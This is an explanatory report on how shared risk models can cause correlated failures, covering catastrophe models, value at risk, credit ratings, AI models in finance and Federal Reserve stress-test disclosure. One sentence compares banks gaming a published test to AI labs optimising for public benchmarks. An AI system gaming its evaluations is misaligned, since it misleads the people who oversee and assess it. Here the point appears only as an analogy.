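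Florida also paid universities nearly $2.7 million to develop a public hurricane model. In 2007 the commission had not yet approved it, and RMS complained that it predicted higher losses than any other model. A disagreement like this is useful if it leads regulators to find out which model is wrong. The state has maintained the public model, and reviewers examined version 8.3 in May 2025, according to the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Professional Team Report* (2025).

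Every approved model must pass the same review, so an error in the standards could affect all of them. In November 2025, five of the commission's twelve seats were vacant, including those for experts in meteorology, statistics and computer systems. The team that visits vendors still had specialists in all three fields, but the commission, which makes the final decision, had fewer experts to question their advice.

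### Checking vendors' models in London

Insurers at Lloyd's must validate a vendor's model before using it in an internal model under Solvency II. Lloyd's *External catastrophe Model validation* (2012) shows how an insurer might do this for RMS version 11. The insurer studies how the model works, using independent sources as well as the vendor's material. It then compares the model with its own policies and past losses, and recommends any adjustments. The more a type of disaster could cost the insurer, the more thorough the checks should be.

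Two insurers that use the same software can therefore reach different estimates. One may insure many older buildings that the model treats as stronger than they are, and raise its estimates to correct for this. Validation is less likely to find an error in the frequency of rare storms, because an insurer's loss records rarely go back far enough to reveal it.

The Lloyd's example also includes four vendors' estimates of average annual hurricane losses on Florida homes. The first column of figures is based only on past storms, and the second on each vendor's full catalogue of simulated storms.

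| Vendor | Past storms | Simulated storms | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMS (version 11) | $2.67 billion | $3.47 billion | 30% |
| AIR | $2.84 billion | $3.62 billion | 27% |
| EQECAT | $3.26 billion | $3.99 billion | 22% |
| Applied Research Associates | $4.13 billion | $5.28 billion | 28% |

Even for past storms, the highest estimate is 55% above the lowest. But when vendors switch to simulated storms, their estimates all rise by similar amounts. This suggests that the models differ much more in how they calculate wind and damage than in the storms they simulate. The totals could still hide differences between parts of Florida.

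The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority does something similar to the white paper's proposed test of a flawed model. It told Cundy that its stress tests check whether insurers depend too much on one vendor, and that they include models from outside the dominant companies. It also does its own research to challenge the vendors, such as a 2018 study of how US hurricanes cluster. This gives supervisors a second view of the risk even when an insurer has only one model, but if all insurers relied on the regulator's research, a mistake in it would affect them all.

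### More choice, but fewer models per insurer

Florida's public model and the Oasis platform have made more models available. Oasis lets insurers run models from different developers on one system, which reduces the cost of trying another model. In 2015 the Lloyd's Market Association was organising a trial in which every Lloyd's insurer could test the Applied Research Associates hurricane model on its own data. EIOPA has also considered using open-source models and models from Oasis in its own work.

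Having more models to choose from has not made insurers in Bermuda use more of them. The island's regulator has tracked their choices since 2011, and by 2024 the share relying on a single vendor had reached 86.7%. Neither monitoring alone nor the white paper's warning reversed the trend. These figures cover only Bermuda, so they don't directly test the measures in Florida, London or the EU.

Heinrich and colleagues treat the early part of this trend as a loss of diversity. But in their simulation, the market becomes safer when firms use different models from one another, and by that standard Bermuda's shift away from RMS was an improvement. The simulation can't show whether this improvement makes up for the loss of second opinions within firms, because each simulated firm uses only one model.

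## Shared models of market and mortgage risk in finance

A bank that acts on a model of market risk can change the market, whereas an insurer that relies on a bad hurricane model doesn't change the weather. The bank's sales push down the prices that its model uses to estimate risk. If many firms follow similar models, they can cause the losses they were trying to avoid, even if each model was accurate to begin with.

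### How a loss limit can force sales

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, often 1%. According to the Boston Fed's *Issues in Finance* (2000), firms use such estimates to learn the chance of a bad outcome so that they can reduce the risk their lenders bear.

The simplest calculation assumes that daily returns follow a bell curve, where returns fall more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average on 1% of days. The standard deviation of daily returns is called daily volatility. A $100 million position with a daily volatility of 1% therefore has a VaR of about $2.3 million. Its owner can expect to lose more than that on two or three trading days a year, but VaR doesn't show how much more.

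Banks use VaR to limit how much risk their traders take. Since the late 1990s, international rules have also let banks use approved VaR models to calculate how much capital they need for trading. Suppose a bank has a $100 million position and a VaR limit of $2.3 million. If volatility doubles to 2%, the position's VaR rises to $4.7 million, and the bank has to sell half of it.

This is sensible for one bank, but if many banks have the same limit and own the same asset, their sales will make its price more volatile. In the table, every bank starts with $100 million of the asset, and daily volatility rises by 0.1 percentage points for every $10 million that each bank sells.

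| Stage | Daily volatility | Largest position within the limit | Each bank sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | 1% | $100 million | – |
| First round | 2% | $50 million | $50 million |
| Second round | 2.5% | $40 million | $10 million |
| Third round | 2.6% | $38.5 million | $1.5 million |

The sales soon die out, after each bank has sold about $62 million instead of $50 million. If buyers were scarcer and each sale affected volatility twice as much, each bank would sell about $71 million. The example leaves out the fall in price, which would reduce the banks' capital and might lead them to tighten their limits.

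Avinash Persaud, then head of research at State Street Bank, warned about this problem in *Sending the Herd off the Cliff Edge* (2000), when policymakers were promoting risk management that responds to market prices. He argued that traders herd and that good investments are hard to tell from unsustainable ones in the short run. In the simple version of the argument given in Institutional Investor's *Mass in Motion*, a small rise in an asset's volatility sets off the risk alarms at a few banks with large holdings, and they all begin to sell.

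Persaud worried in *Liquidity Black Holes* (2002) that this kind of risk management was spreading from banks to other financial institutions. A falling market needs buyers who don't follow the same rule as the sellers. A pension fund that won't need its money for 20 years can buy when banks have to sell, but not if it has adopted the banks' short-term limits.

Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, reached a similar conclusion with several colleagues in *An Academic Response to Basel II* (2001). They objected that VaR treats risk as coming from outside the market, when traders' reactions produce part of it. Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin later compared this to London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed when it opened in 2000. People adjusted their steps to the movement, which made the bridge sway more. An engineer who assumed that everyone walked independently would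 have thought it almost impossible for so many to step in time.

### Do banks really sell together?

The best-known example is from Japan. Between June and September 2003, the yield on ten-year Japanese government bonds rose from about 0.5% to about 1.6% as their prices fell. Many Japanese banks owned these bonds and had VaR limits, and the rise in volatility led them to sell. Traders called the episode the "VaR shock". But yields also rose in the United States that summer, and Japan's economic outlook was improving, so the limits were probably not the only cause.

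In *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk* (2014), Tobias Adrian and Hyun Song Shin found that large financial firms had less debt relative to their capital when value-at-risk (VaR) was high. VaR limits would have this effect, but so would nervous lenders refusing to renew their loans.

Philippe Jorion's *Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk* (2007) provides evidence against the theory, finding that the quarterly trading revenues of US banks were only weakly correlated. A common rule can't make banks sell the same asset if they own different ones. But Jorion's data ended before the 2008 crisis, and quarterly figures can hide a few days of joint selling.

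Banks with the same limit may also react at different speeds. Suppose volatility doubles and stays high for ten days. A model that weights the last 250 trading days equally would raise its VaR by only about 6%. RiskMetrics, which J.P. Morgan published in 1994 and many firms adopted, gives recent days more weight and would raise VaR by about 54%. A market where some firms use each method would have fewer forced sales at the start, even though neither method is always better.

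The mechanism is plausible and fits several episodes, but its effect depends on how many firms own the same assets, which outsiders seldom know. Better risk management at each bank can't remove this danger. Persaud later argued that even the best banks invest too little in the stability of the whole system, because other firms receive much of the benefit. VoxEU's *Why bank risk models failed* discusses using regulation and taxes instead to counter the incentives that lead traders to buy more of whatever is generally considered safe.

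### August 2007

In August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable investment funds lost large amounts within days. They were quant funds, which pick stocks with statistical models. Many bought stocks that their models rated highly and shorted those rated poorly, selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. A fall in the whole market should have had little effect on these funds, because gains on their short positions would offset losses on the stocks they owned.

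Press reports put the funds' losses for the month so far at 5% to 30%. David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, told the Financial Times that the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a bell curve, a loss of even seven standard deviations would happen about once in three billion years, so the models were missing something.

In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) tried to work out what happened to quantitative funds that month. They couldn't see what the funds owned, so they simulated how typical strategies would have performed. A 2007 version of their work used a very simple strategy of buying, each day, the stocks that did worse than average the day before and selling short those that did better. They assumed that for every $1 from its investors, a fund held $4 of stocks and had sold another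 $4 short, which is about the leverage it would have needed in 2007 to match the strategy's returns in 1998.

| August 2007 | Strategy's return | Return with leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.2% | −4.6% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.8% | −11.3% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.9% | −11.4% |
| Friday 10 | +5.9% | +23.7% |

The leveraged fund would have lost about 25% in three days. If it had kept its strategy and leverage through Friday, it would have ended the four days down about 7%. A fund that closed its positions on Thursday night would have missed the recovery.

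If bad news had made the stocks less valuable, their prices probably would not have rebounded so quickly. Khandani and Lo inferred that one or more large funds had closed their positions in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. Selling the stocks they owned pushed those prices down, and buying back the ones they had shorted pushed those prices up. Any fund with a similar portfolio lost money on both sides, and some then had to sell too.

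The 2008 study tested this explanation with portfolios based on five common ways to value stocks, and found signs that funds had begun closing such positions in July. It also simulated a market maker, a trader who earns small profits by buying from people in a hurry to sell and selling to people in a hurry to buy. This strategy lost heavily in the week of 6 August but made money before and after. In the journal version of *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo date two bursts of selling to 1 August, between 10:45 and 11:30 am, and 6 August, from the market's opening until 1 pm. They also infer that market makers began to withdraw their money on 8 August, which left fewer buyers for anyone who had to sell.

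Khandani and Lo inferred all of this from simulated portfolios. They did not identify the first seller or show that real funds held the stocks in their simulations. But the losses, the quick rebound and the market maker's results fit forced selling better than a change in the companies' value.

Even without sharing software, the funds could end up with similar portfolios by studying the same stock prices and academic research, much as Knight and Leveson's programmers wrote separate programs that failed on the same inputs. A fund could not find out by testing its own model how many competitors would try to sell the same stocks on the same day.

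Lo told CFO magazine that the growth of funds with several strategies had strengthened these links, because a loss in one strategy can lead a fund to cut back on the others. In August 1998, a crisis in the credit markets brought down the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management but didn't affect funds that bought and shorted stocks. By 2007, trouble in credit could spread to those funds. The stock sales did fairly limited damage, and the much larger crisis that followed came from mortgages.

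### Triple-A mortgages

The ratings of mortgage securities were more like a shared safety test. A bank makes one of these securities by combining thousands of home loans and selling investors the right to the payments. It divides the security into layers called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the top one loses money only after all the others have lost everything. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, rated most of these tranches, and their highest grade was triple-A.

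The safety of the top tranche depends on whether many borrowers default together. Suppose a security contains 1,000 loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and the top tranche loses money if more than 150 default. If defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is less than one in a million. Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a housing crash, and that 46% of borrowers default in a crash and 6% otherwise. Each loan still has a 10% chance of default, but the top tranche now has a 10% chance of losing money.

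The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given little weight to the chance of a sharp nationwide fall in house prices. Rating agencies also rated collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which mostly combined lower tranches from many mortgage securities. About 80% of a typical CDO received a triple-A rating, on the assumption that the securities inside it would not all fail together. The agencies relied on the ratings they had already given those securities, so errors in those ratings carried over to the CDO ratings.

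Regulation gave investors a strong reason to use the ratings even if they doubted them. Under a US rule from 2001, a bank needed $1.60 of capital for every $100 of triple-A mortgage securities, compared with $4 for ordinary home loans that it kept. Rules for money market funds and insurers also depended on ratings, and many pension funds had similar policies of their own.

The bank that created a security chose which agencies would rate it and paid their fees. Moody's earned $199 million from rating mortgage securities, CDOs and similar products in 2000, and $887 million in 2006. Some former employees told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the company had become too concerned with market share, but its executives denied this. Even if no agency was deliberately lenient, a bank could choose the one whose model produced the highest ratings.

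Investors often wanted ratings from two agencies, but a second rating added little protection. All the agencies had mostly seen data from years when house prices were rising, and all earned their fees in the same way.

Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006, and downgraded 73% to junk, according to the commission. The commission's majority called the agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown".

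Downgrades did not always lead to large losses, however. In *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2018), Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig found that triple-A securities issued by banks without government backing had lost an average of 2.3% by the end of 2013. CDOs did much worse. In *Collateral Damage* (2011), Larry Cordell, Yilin Huang and Meredith Williams estimated that CDOs built mainly from mortgage securities and similar assets would lose 65% of their original value across all tranches. The assumption about correlation did more damage in CDOs because a single housing crash could wipe out most of the lower tranches that a CDO contained.

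The crisis was also worse than the final losses on triple-A securities would suggest because many banks had borrowed against these assets for only days or weeks at a time. When investors stopped trusting the ratings, they could not quickly tell good securities from bad ones, and many refused to lend against either. The failure of one widely used test therefore spread from bank to bank, as those that could not renew their loans had to sell assets, which reduced the value of what other banks owned.

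### Removing ratings from the rules

Section 939A of the Dodd–Frank Act, a broad reform of US financial regulation passed in 2010, required federal agencies to replace every reference to credit ratings in their rules with another standard of creditworthiness. Banks now have to do their own analysis before they buy a bond. Regulators also introduced a formula to set the capital that banks need for mortgage securities and similar products, based on the underlying loans, how many of them are in trouble, and which losses a tranche would take.

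The formula has an advantage over a rating, because anyone can check how it works and nobody pays to have it applied leniently. But every bank that uses it is exposed to any mistake in it. Removing one shared measure doesn't necessarily lead firms to develop their own, especially when a regulator needs to compare the firms.

Insurance regulators went further towards a single model. Dodd–Frank's order to federal agencies did not cover the states, which regulate US insurers, but the NAIC had already begun to replace ratings for mortgage securities in 2009. It hired the investment company PIMCO to estimate the losses on each security, and all insurers' capital requirements then depended on those estimates. Bo Becker, Marcus Opp and Farzad Saidi found that the reform reduced the capital insurers needed by more than $18 billion. This shows how much capital one change to a common standard can affect,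 but not that PIMCO's model was wrong, because much of the reduction came from how the new rules used the estimates.

Outside regulation, investors still rely on ratings. Ramin Baghai, Bo Becker and Stefan Pitschner studied the written policies that tell fund managers which bonds they may buy and found no decline in the use of ratings after the crisis. The three largest agencies still issue the great majority of ratings, and issuers still pay for most of them.

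Dodd–Frank also made rating agencies easier to sue and increased oversight of them, but it is unclear whether this improved ratings. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015), by Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang, found that after the law passed, agencies gave corporate bonds lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and their downgrades became less informative. The study covered corporate bonds, not mortgage securities, but it suggests that a shared evaluator can become more cautious without becoming more accurate.

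### Common AI models in financial firms

Financial regulators now worry that AI models could create a similar dependence. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warns that if many banks and insurers use models with the same weakness, they could all misjudge a risk and charge too little or too much for credit. Some households or businesses might also lose access to a service at every firm at once. In financial markets, the danger is closer to the VaR problem because firms with similar AI trading strategies could build up similar positions and sell them together in a crisis.

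In April 2025 these were mostly concerns about the future. The Bank of England found that firms overall were only beginning to use AI to manage credit risk, although insurers already used it widely to set prices. AI systems that trade on their own did not appear to be common. In a 2024 survey, the most common current or planned use was improving internal processes, reported by 72% of firms. About half of respondents only partially understood the AI they used, so many firms would probably struggle to tell whether their model had the same weakness as a competitor's.

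The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities in different countries, asked its members how they track these risks. Its report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), draws on 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most respondents collect data on AI use, but few look for signs that AI is making markets move together. Fewer than half collect their data every year, and none do so more often.

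The FSB has found little evidence so far that AI has affected markets by making firms act alike. This is only mildly reassuring because so few authorities are looking for such effects, and the FSB acknowledges that direct measures, such as stress tests of how AI models interact, don't yet exist. For now, it suggests tracking how many firms use each popular model and where the models' training data comes from. Like the figures on Bermuda's insurers, this information would show concentration but not how often the models make the same mistakes.

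The cost of building a large model makes concentration hard to avoid. The FSB notes that a financial firm often has to choose between a leading company's generative AI model and none at all. The Bank of England sees forces both for and against concentration, since building models is expensive but many open-source ones are available.

In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board began a consultation on how financial firms should manage AI. It published the final version in October, with 12 recommended practices, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). One is for firms to consider how concentrated their AI supply chains are and how they would keep operating if a supplier failed. The practices are voluntary and mainly cover what each firm should do. A bank can plan for the loss of its own supplier, but it usually can't see how many competitors would make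 the same bad trade because they use the same model.

### Do AI traders herd?

Experiments give some idea of how AI models behave when they trade. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), both economists in the Federal Reserve System, repeated a well-known herding study using AI models instead of people. The original study, by Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino, tested 32 finance professionals in London.

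Traders buy or sell an asset that is worth either 0 or 100. Each gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time and can see the earlier trades. The price starts at 50 and changes with each trade. A trader herds if they get a good signal but sell because others have been selling.

In the first version, the price fully reflects the information in earlier trades, so traders always do best to follow their own signals. The AI models did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In the second version, the price adjusts slowly because it is uncertain whether there is any news, and copying others can be profitable. The AI models followed their own signals 97% of the time, compared with 51% for the professionals, and never herded.

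The models still made poor trades. In the second version, herding would have been the best choice in more than a third of their decisions, but they often ignored what other traders' decisions revealed. In one case, sales had driven the price down to 15.52 when a model received a bad signal. On its own, a bad signal leaves a 30% chance that the asset is worth 100, so the model valued it at 30 and decided to buy. But the price already implied only about a 16% chance, which the bad signal lowered to about 7%, so the model should have sold.

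The models herded much more when Hansen and Lee told them when herding would be profitable. With this guidance, herding was the best choice in about 82% of decisions in the second version, and the models herded in 47%. Their expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Hansen and Lee used the guidance to imitate how a financial firm might tune a model to make money. Less herding by an ordinary chatbot is therefore weak evidence about the systems that trading firms would use.

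Another test changed only the colours of the signals. When red meant good news and green meant bad news, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet traded much as before. Amazon's Nova Pro also remained mostly rational, and Meta's Llama 3 sometimes followed the crowd. If all traders had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they would all have bought on bad news and sold on good news.

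Hansen and Lee also gave the models different roles, such as a professional trader, a robo-advisor or a typical person driven partly by greed and fear, but the results hardly changed. If many firms run the same model and vary it only through instructions, the market could therefore have much less variety than its range of customers and assigned roles suggests.

In this experiment, herding means only copying others, but firms that use the same AI model can act alike without copying each other. If 50 funds use one model to read the same company report, each may treat the result as its own signal, and all 50 may sell. Economists call this spurious herding, but it can move prices as much as copying does. Hansen and Lee say that they did not study this kind of monoculture.

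The four models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and a small game with one asset is much simpler than a real market. Hansen and Lee were still presenting the work in June 2026, at a conference of the Bank of Finland and the European Systemic Risk Board. Discussing the study, Haoyang Liu pointed out that AI could increase or reduce herding, and that herding could make markets more or less stable. Copying others can spread useful information, for example when people withdraw money from a bank that really is insolvent.

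Other experiments give mixed results. Hansen and Lee cite work by Henning and colleagues in which AI traders kept prices close to an asset's true value, which suggests fewer bubbles. They also cite del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that AI models' price predictions varied less than people's. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (2026), irrelevant cues changed the investments that AI models recommended. If the same cue reached many customers of one model, it could push them all in the same direction.

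Evidence from real markets is scarce. Cheng, Lin and Zhao, whose work the FSB cites, found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, price volatility, and the gap between buying and selling prices. Investors apparently relied on ChatGPT enough for outages to affect the market, but the finding doesn't show whether ChatGPT had been leading them to make the same trades.

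## The Federal Reserve and "model monoculture" in bank stress tests

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses one set of models to estimate how much each of the country's largest banks would lose in a severe recession. The results help determine how much capital each bank must maintain to absorb losses. For years the Fed kept many details of these models secret, partly because it worried that banks would copy the models. It published the details in October 2025, and in September 2026 it adopted rules that keep the models and scenarios open to public comment. Michael Barr, the only governor to vote against the rules, had warned that publication could lead to a "model monoculture".

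### How the test works

The first stress test took place in 2009, during the financial crisis, when investors couldn't tell which banks were safe. Regulators tested 19 large institutions and told ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion. Nine of the ten found private money by the deadline, according to *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025). Barr worked at the US Treasury in 2009.

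The Dodd–Frank Act made the test permanent. Banks with at least $250 billion in assets take it every year, and most of those with $100 billion to $250 billion take it every other year. The Fed first uses 28 variables, such as unemployment and house prices, to describe an imaginary recession. Unemployment normally peaks at 10% or more.

The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) lists 21 models that convert this recession into losses and income at each bank over nine quarters. For most loans, the Fed uses a simple formula:

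expected loss = probability of default × share of the loan lost × amount owed at default

The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Disclosure of the Models* (2017) gives the example of a $1 million loan with a 1% chance of default, on which the bank would lose 20% of the money if the borrower defaulted. The expected loss is $2,000, but it would be $10,000 if the recession in the stress test raised the chance of default to 5%. Banks with large trading operations are also tested against a sudden market shock. The Fed assumes that every bank stays the same size throughout the test, so a bank can't pass by planning to lend less.

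Since 2020, each bank's stress test result has directly affected its stress capital buffer, which is capital it must hold on top of the minimum. The Fed measures capital as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier assets more heavily. The buffer is the drop from the bank's starting percentage to its lowest percentage in the test, plus a year of planned dividends, and it can't be less than 2.5%.

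A bank that starts at 12%, falls to 9.2% and plans dividends worth 0.6% of its risk-weighted assets therefore has a buffer of 3.4%. If those assets total $500 billion, the buffer is $17 billion. An error of half a percentage point in the Fed's models would change the buffer by $2.5 billion, so banks have good reason to want to know how the models work.

The larger banks must also run the Fed's recession scenario through their own models. This gives supervisors a second estimate of the same losses, but it is a useful check only if a bank's models differ from the Fed's.

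### Why the Fed kept the details secret

The Fed published each bank's results and a general description of its models from early on. In December 2017 it proposed to also publish some of the models' main equations, loss rates for groups of similar loans, and portfolios of made-up loans with the losses its models projected for them. Outsiders could run their own models on the made-up loans and compare the results. The Fed adopted this plan in 2019 but still refused to publish everything. Its *Enhanced Disclosure of the Models* (2019) gives two main reasons.

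One danger was that banks could change their businesses to get better stress test results without reducing their risk. If several banks bought an asset because the models treated it favourably, a fall in its price would hurt them all. The other was that banks might use models like the Fed's instead of building their own ability to measure risk. The Fed called this a "model monoculture" and warned that banks could then miss risks particular to them. Slides from a 2017 Boston Fed symposium also list the two dangers separately.

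The Fed cited only one source for the danger of monoculture, a 2013 Wall Street Journal opinion article in which Til Schuermann argued that banks had an incentive to imitate the Fed's models. The models were still largely secret in 2013, so publication can't be the only source of that incentive. A bank whose own models showed smaller losses than the Fed's could plan dividends that the Fed would then block.

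The Fed received 12 letters about its 2017 proposal. Some writers wanted full disclosure because they expected outside scrutiny to make the models more accurate, while others didn't want banks to be able to predict the test perfectly.

### A lawsuit and two votes

US agencies normally publish a proposed rule and consider comments before they adopt it. Banks' trade associations argued that the Fed should do the same with its models and scenarios, because these determined a binding requirement. In December 2024 the Fed promised to publish them for comment, and the associations sued it the same month.

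GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models* reports that the Board of Governors voted 6–1 on 24 October 2025 to propose the change. Four governors explained their positions in papers that are each titled *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*. Bowman (2025), Waller (2025) and Miran (2025) supported the proposal, and Barr (2025) opposed it.

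The Fed released full documentation of the models with the proposal, including equations, coefficients, known limitations and the alternatives it had considered. The models were therefore public before anyone could comment on whether the Fed should release them. Barr objected because the Fed could not take the details back if the comments persuaded it that publication was a mistake.

Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised the changes on 30 September 2026, again by 6–1. The Fed will now invite comments every year on the scenarios and on any major changes to the models. 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that the final rules are mostly the same as the proposals. Banks with large trading operations will face two market shocks each year, and the Fed will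 use whichever causes the larger loss. This makes the test a little harder to game, because a bank that protects itself against one shock could still lose heavily in the other.

From 2028, the Fed will also average each bank's two most recent results. It expects the reforms to cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half. Averaging alone would do this if results varied independently from year to year, because each new result replaces the one from two years earlier and moves the average by half the difference between them. But if a bank becomes riskier, its buffer takes two tests to reflect this fully.

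### Fairness and accuracy

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, defends publication partly as a matter of due process. She argues that secrecy made it hard for banks to plan their capital and that they had no meaningful way to appeal. She also regrets that the Board acted only once a lawsuit had become inevitable. The due process argument doesn't depend on whether publication makes the test better at finding risk, because a bank can reasonably ask to see the calculation behind a requirement worth billions of dollars even if the calculation is correct.

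Christopher Waller and Stephen Miran put more weight on accuracy. Waller expects public feedback to improve the models and scenarios. Miran calls the test "obscure since inception" and argues that it has never faced the rigorous examination that disclosure will bring. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* that two provisions in the final framework came from the public's suggestions.

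Barr doubts that feedback will make the test more accurate overall, because banks have a reason to report only the errors that cost them money. Suppose the models make ten errors for one bank, each worth $2 billion in required capital. Five make the requirement too high and five make it too low, so the total is right. If the bank points out the first five and the Fed fixes them, every correction is justified, but the bank's requirement ends up $10 billion too low. Academics and public interest groups could report the other five, but they have less money at stake and can't see the bank's loan data.

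Barr also expects the models to become outdated, since each major change will have to go through public comment. That can take much longer than a bank needs to start selling a new kind of loan. In the first round, the Fed extended the comment period by a month, to 21 February 2026, to give people more time to analyse the issues, according to its *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026).

The governors also disagree about how much capital the new models will require. Barr calculates that the changes to the models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised banks' projected capital in the 2024 or 2025 test by about $115 billion, which would mean lower requirements. According to the Fed's proposal, changes to its revenue models would largely offset this. Barr doubts that the offset will last, because the new revenue models rely on the banking industry's own estimates of some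 income and expenses, which gives banks a reason to be optimistic.

If Barr is right about the revenue models, the Fed's estimates and the banks' could become more alike even if no bank copies the Fed. Comparing the two sets of estimates is less useful when either side borrows from the other. In September 2026 the Fed reportedly began another consultation on how to model this kind of income, to better reflect differences between banks' businesses.

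*Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the banks' total capital fell less in the June 2026 test than in any other since the 2020 reform. Barr had considered the proposed scenario mild by past standards, and the Fed made few changes to it. Stronger banks could also explain the result, so it is weak evidence that the test has become too easy. The result did not lower any requirements, because the Board had already voted to keep the existing buffers until 2027 (*Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams*, Bloomberg Government, 2026).

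### Gaming the test and copying the model

Barr warns both that banks will game a published test and that they will neglect their own models. These are nearly opposite behaviours, though people often merge them. To game the test, a bank needs to know where the Fed's models are wrong, which usually requires good models of its own. If it copies the Fed's models instead, it loses the ability to find their errors.

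Suppose the Fed's models project that two kinds of loan would each lose 4% in the recession. A bank's own model correctly projects an 8% loss on the second kind, which pays more interest. If the bank moves $10 billion from the first kind to the second, its projected loss in the Fed's test stays at $400 million, but its true expected loss doubles to $800 million. The bank earns more interest and needs no extra capital.

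If the Fed's estimates are right, a bank that moves into assets with lower projected losses becomes safer, as the capital rules intend. The bank is gaming the test only if it exploits errors in the models, and publishing the models helps both critics and banks find those errors. AI labs can similarly optimise for public benchmarks, so AI testers face the same choice between an open test that outsiders can check and a secret one that is harder to game.

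A bank may copy the Fed's models to avoid the cost of building its own, with no intention of misleading anyone, because only the Fed's models affect its capital requirement. But it then loses its second test and will overlook any risk that the Fed's models don't capture. The loss is smaller than it would be if the two sets of models were independent, because banks and the Fed base their models on many of the same past recessions.

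Both kinds of behaviour could lead banks to buy the same assets. Banks that game the test might all find the same error, while banks that copy the Fed might honestly believe that an asset is safe when its risk has been underestimated. The test would then understate the danger further because, as Barr notes, it leaves out contagion, the additional losses when several large banks get into trouble together. It also assumes that banks don't shrink, so it can't capture forced sales like those of the quant funds in August 2007.

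Gaming and copying need different remedies. A less predictable scenario makes it harder for a bank to prepare for the test, but doesn't require the bank to maintain good models of its own. Supervisors can encourage banks to do so by examining their models and penalising poor ones. Until the 2020 reform, the Fed could block a bank's payments to shareholders because of weaknesses in how it planned its capital. The Fed then moved this assessment into ordinary supervision, after banks complained that it was subjective. That change may have reduced banks' incentive to maintain good models well before the Fed published its own models.

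### Evidence of gaming and copying

Banks have gamed the test before. In the late 2010s, some bought what Barr calls "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. They reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars, but would have become too expensive to renew as a real recession approached. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

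These banks could guess the general shape of the recession without the Fed's full equations, so secrecy about the models had not prevented gaming. But with the full models, a bank can look for errors in how the Fed treats individual assets, and supervisors would find that harder to spot than an unusual hedge. Barr reports that the Fed acknowledges in its proposal that gaming will increase but doesn't estimate the effect on capital.

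Before the financial crisis, regulators also ran a stress test on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that support much of the US mortgage market. Barr argues that this test became formulaic and failed to detect the growing risks. In a letter about the Fed's 2017 proposal, one commenter blamed the test's ineffectiveness on full disclosure of its model. The episode is a good reason to worry that a public test will become outdated, but it is weaker evidence about copying, because a test can miss a danger even when the companies have excellent models of their own.

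The argument that a model monoculture could develop among banks is based more on incentives than on measurements. The Fed's 2019 notice cites an opinion article, and in 2025 Barr wrote only that a monoculture "may" develop. The statements by Bowman, Waller and Miran do not address this warning. Helping banks understand their requirements and letting the public correct the models are both good reasons for disclosure, but neither gives a bank a reason to keep its own models.

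In its 2025 proposal, the Federal Reserve compared its models' projections of the total amount banks would set aside for bad loans with the projections of banks that used a newer accounting standard. The totals were similar, which could mean that both were about right or that large differences between banks cancelled out. The comparison also doesn't track changes over time, so it doesn't show whether the banks had moved towards the Fed's estimates.

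A better test would compare each bank's estimates with the Fed's for each type of loan, before and after October 2025. The made-up portfolios from the 2017 proposal could help, because every bank could estimate losses on the same loans. Agreement alone would not prove that banks had copied the Fed, since estimates should also converge as models become more accurate. It would be more worrying if banks began to repeat errors that the Fed later found in its own models.

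### Barr's alternative

Barr would continue the stress test but no longer use it to calculate each bank's buffer. The Fed would still publish every bank's results, and supervisors could take them into account. Barr thinks separating the test from the buffer would remove the legal case for publishing the models and scenarios for comment, so the Fed could change them quickly and test banks against several different recessions. The Fed has already explored high inflation combined with a weak economy, and the failure of large financial firms that trade with banks.

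Fixed rules would set the buffers instead. Most banks would probably stay at the current minimum of 2.5%. The largest banks with big trading businesses would face an additional requirement linked to their trading risks. In exceptional cases, the Fed could order an individual bank to hold more capital. Barr intends these rules to keep total capital in the system about the same.

This would reduce the reward for gaming, because a better test result would no longer automatically lower a bank's capital requirement. It would also remove one reason to copy the Fed's models, though banks might still do so to save money or avoid arguments with supervisors. According to 鲍, Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, also wants the Fed to use the test flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions, rather than to set capital requirements.

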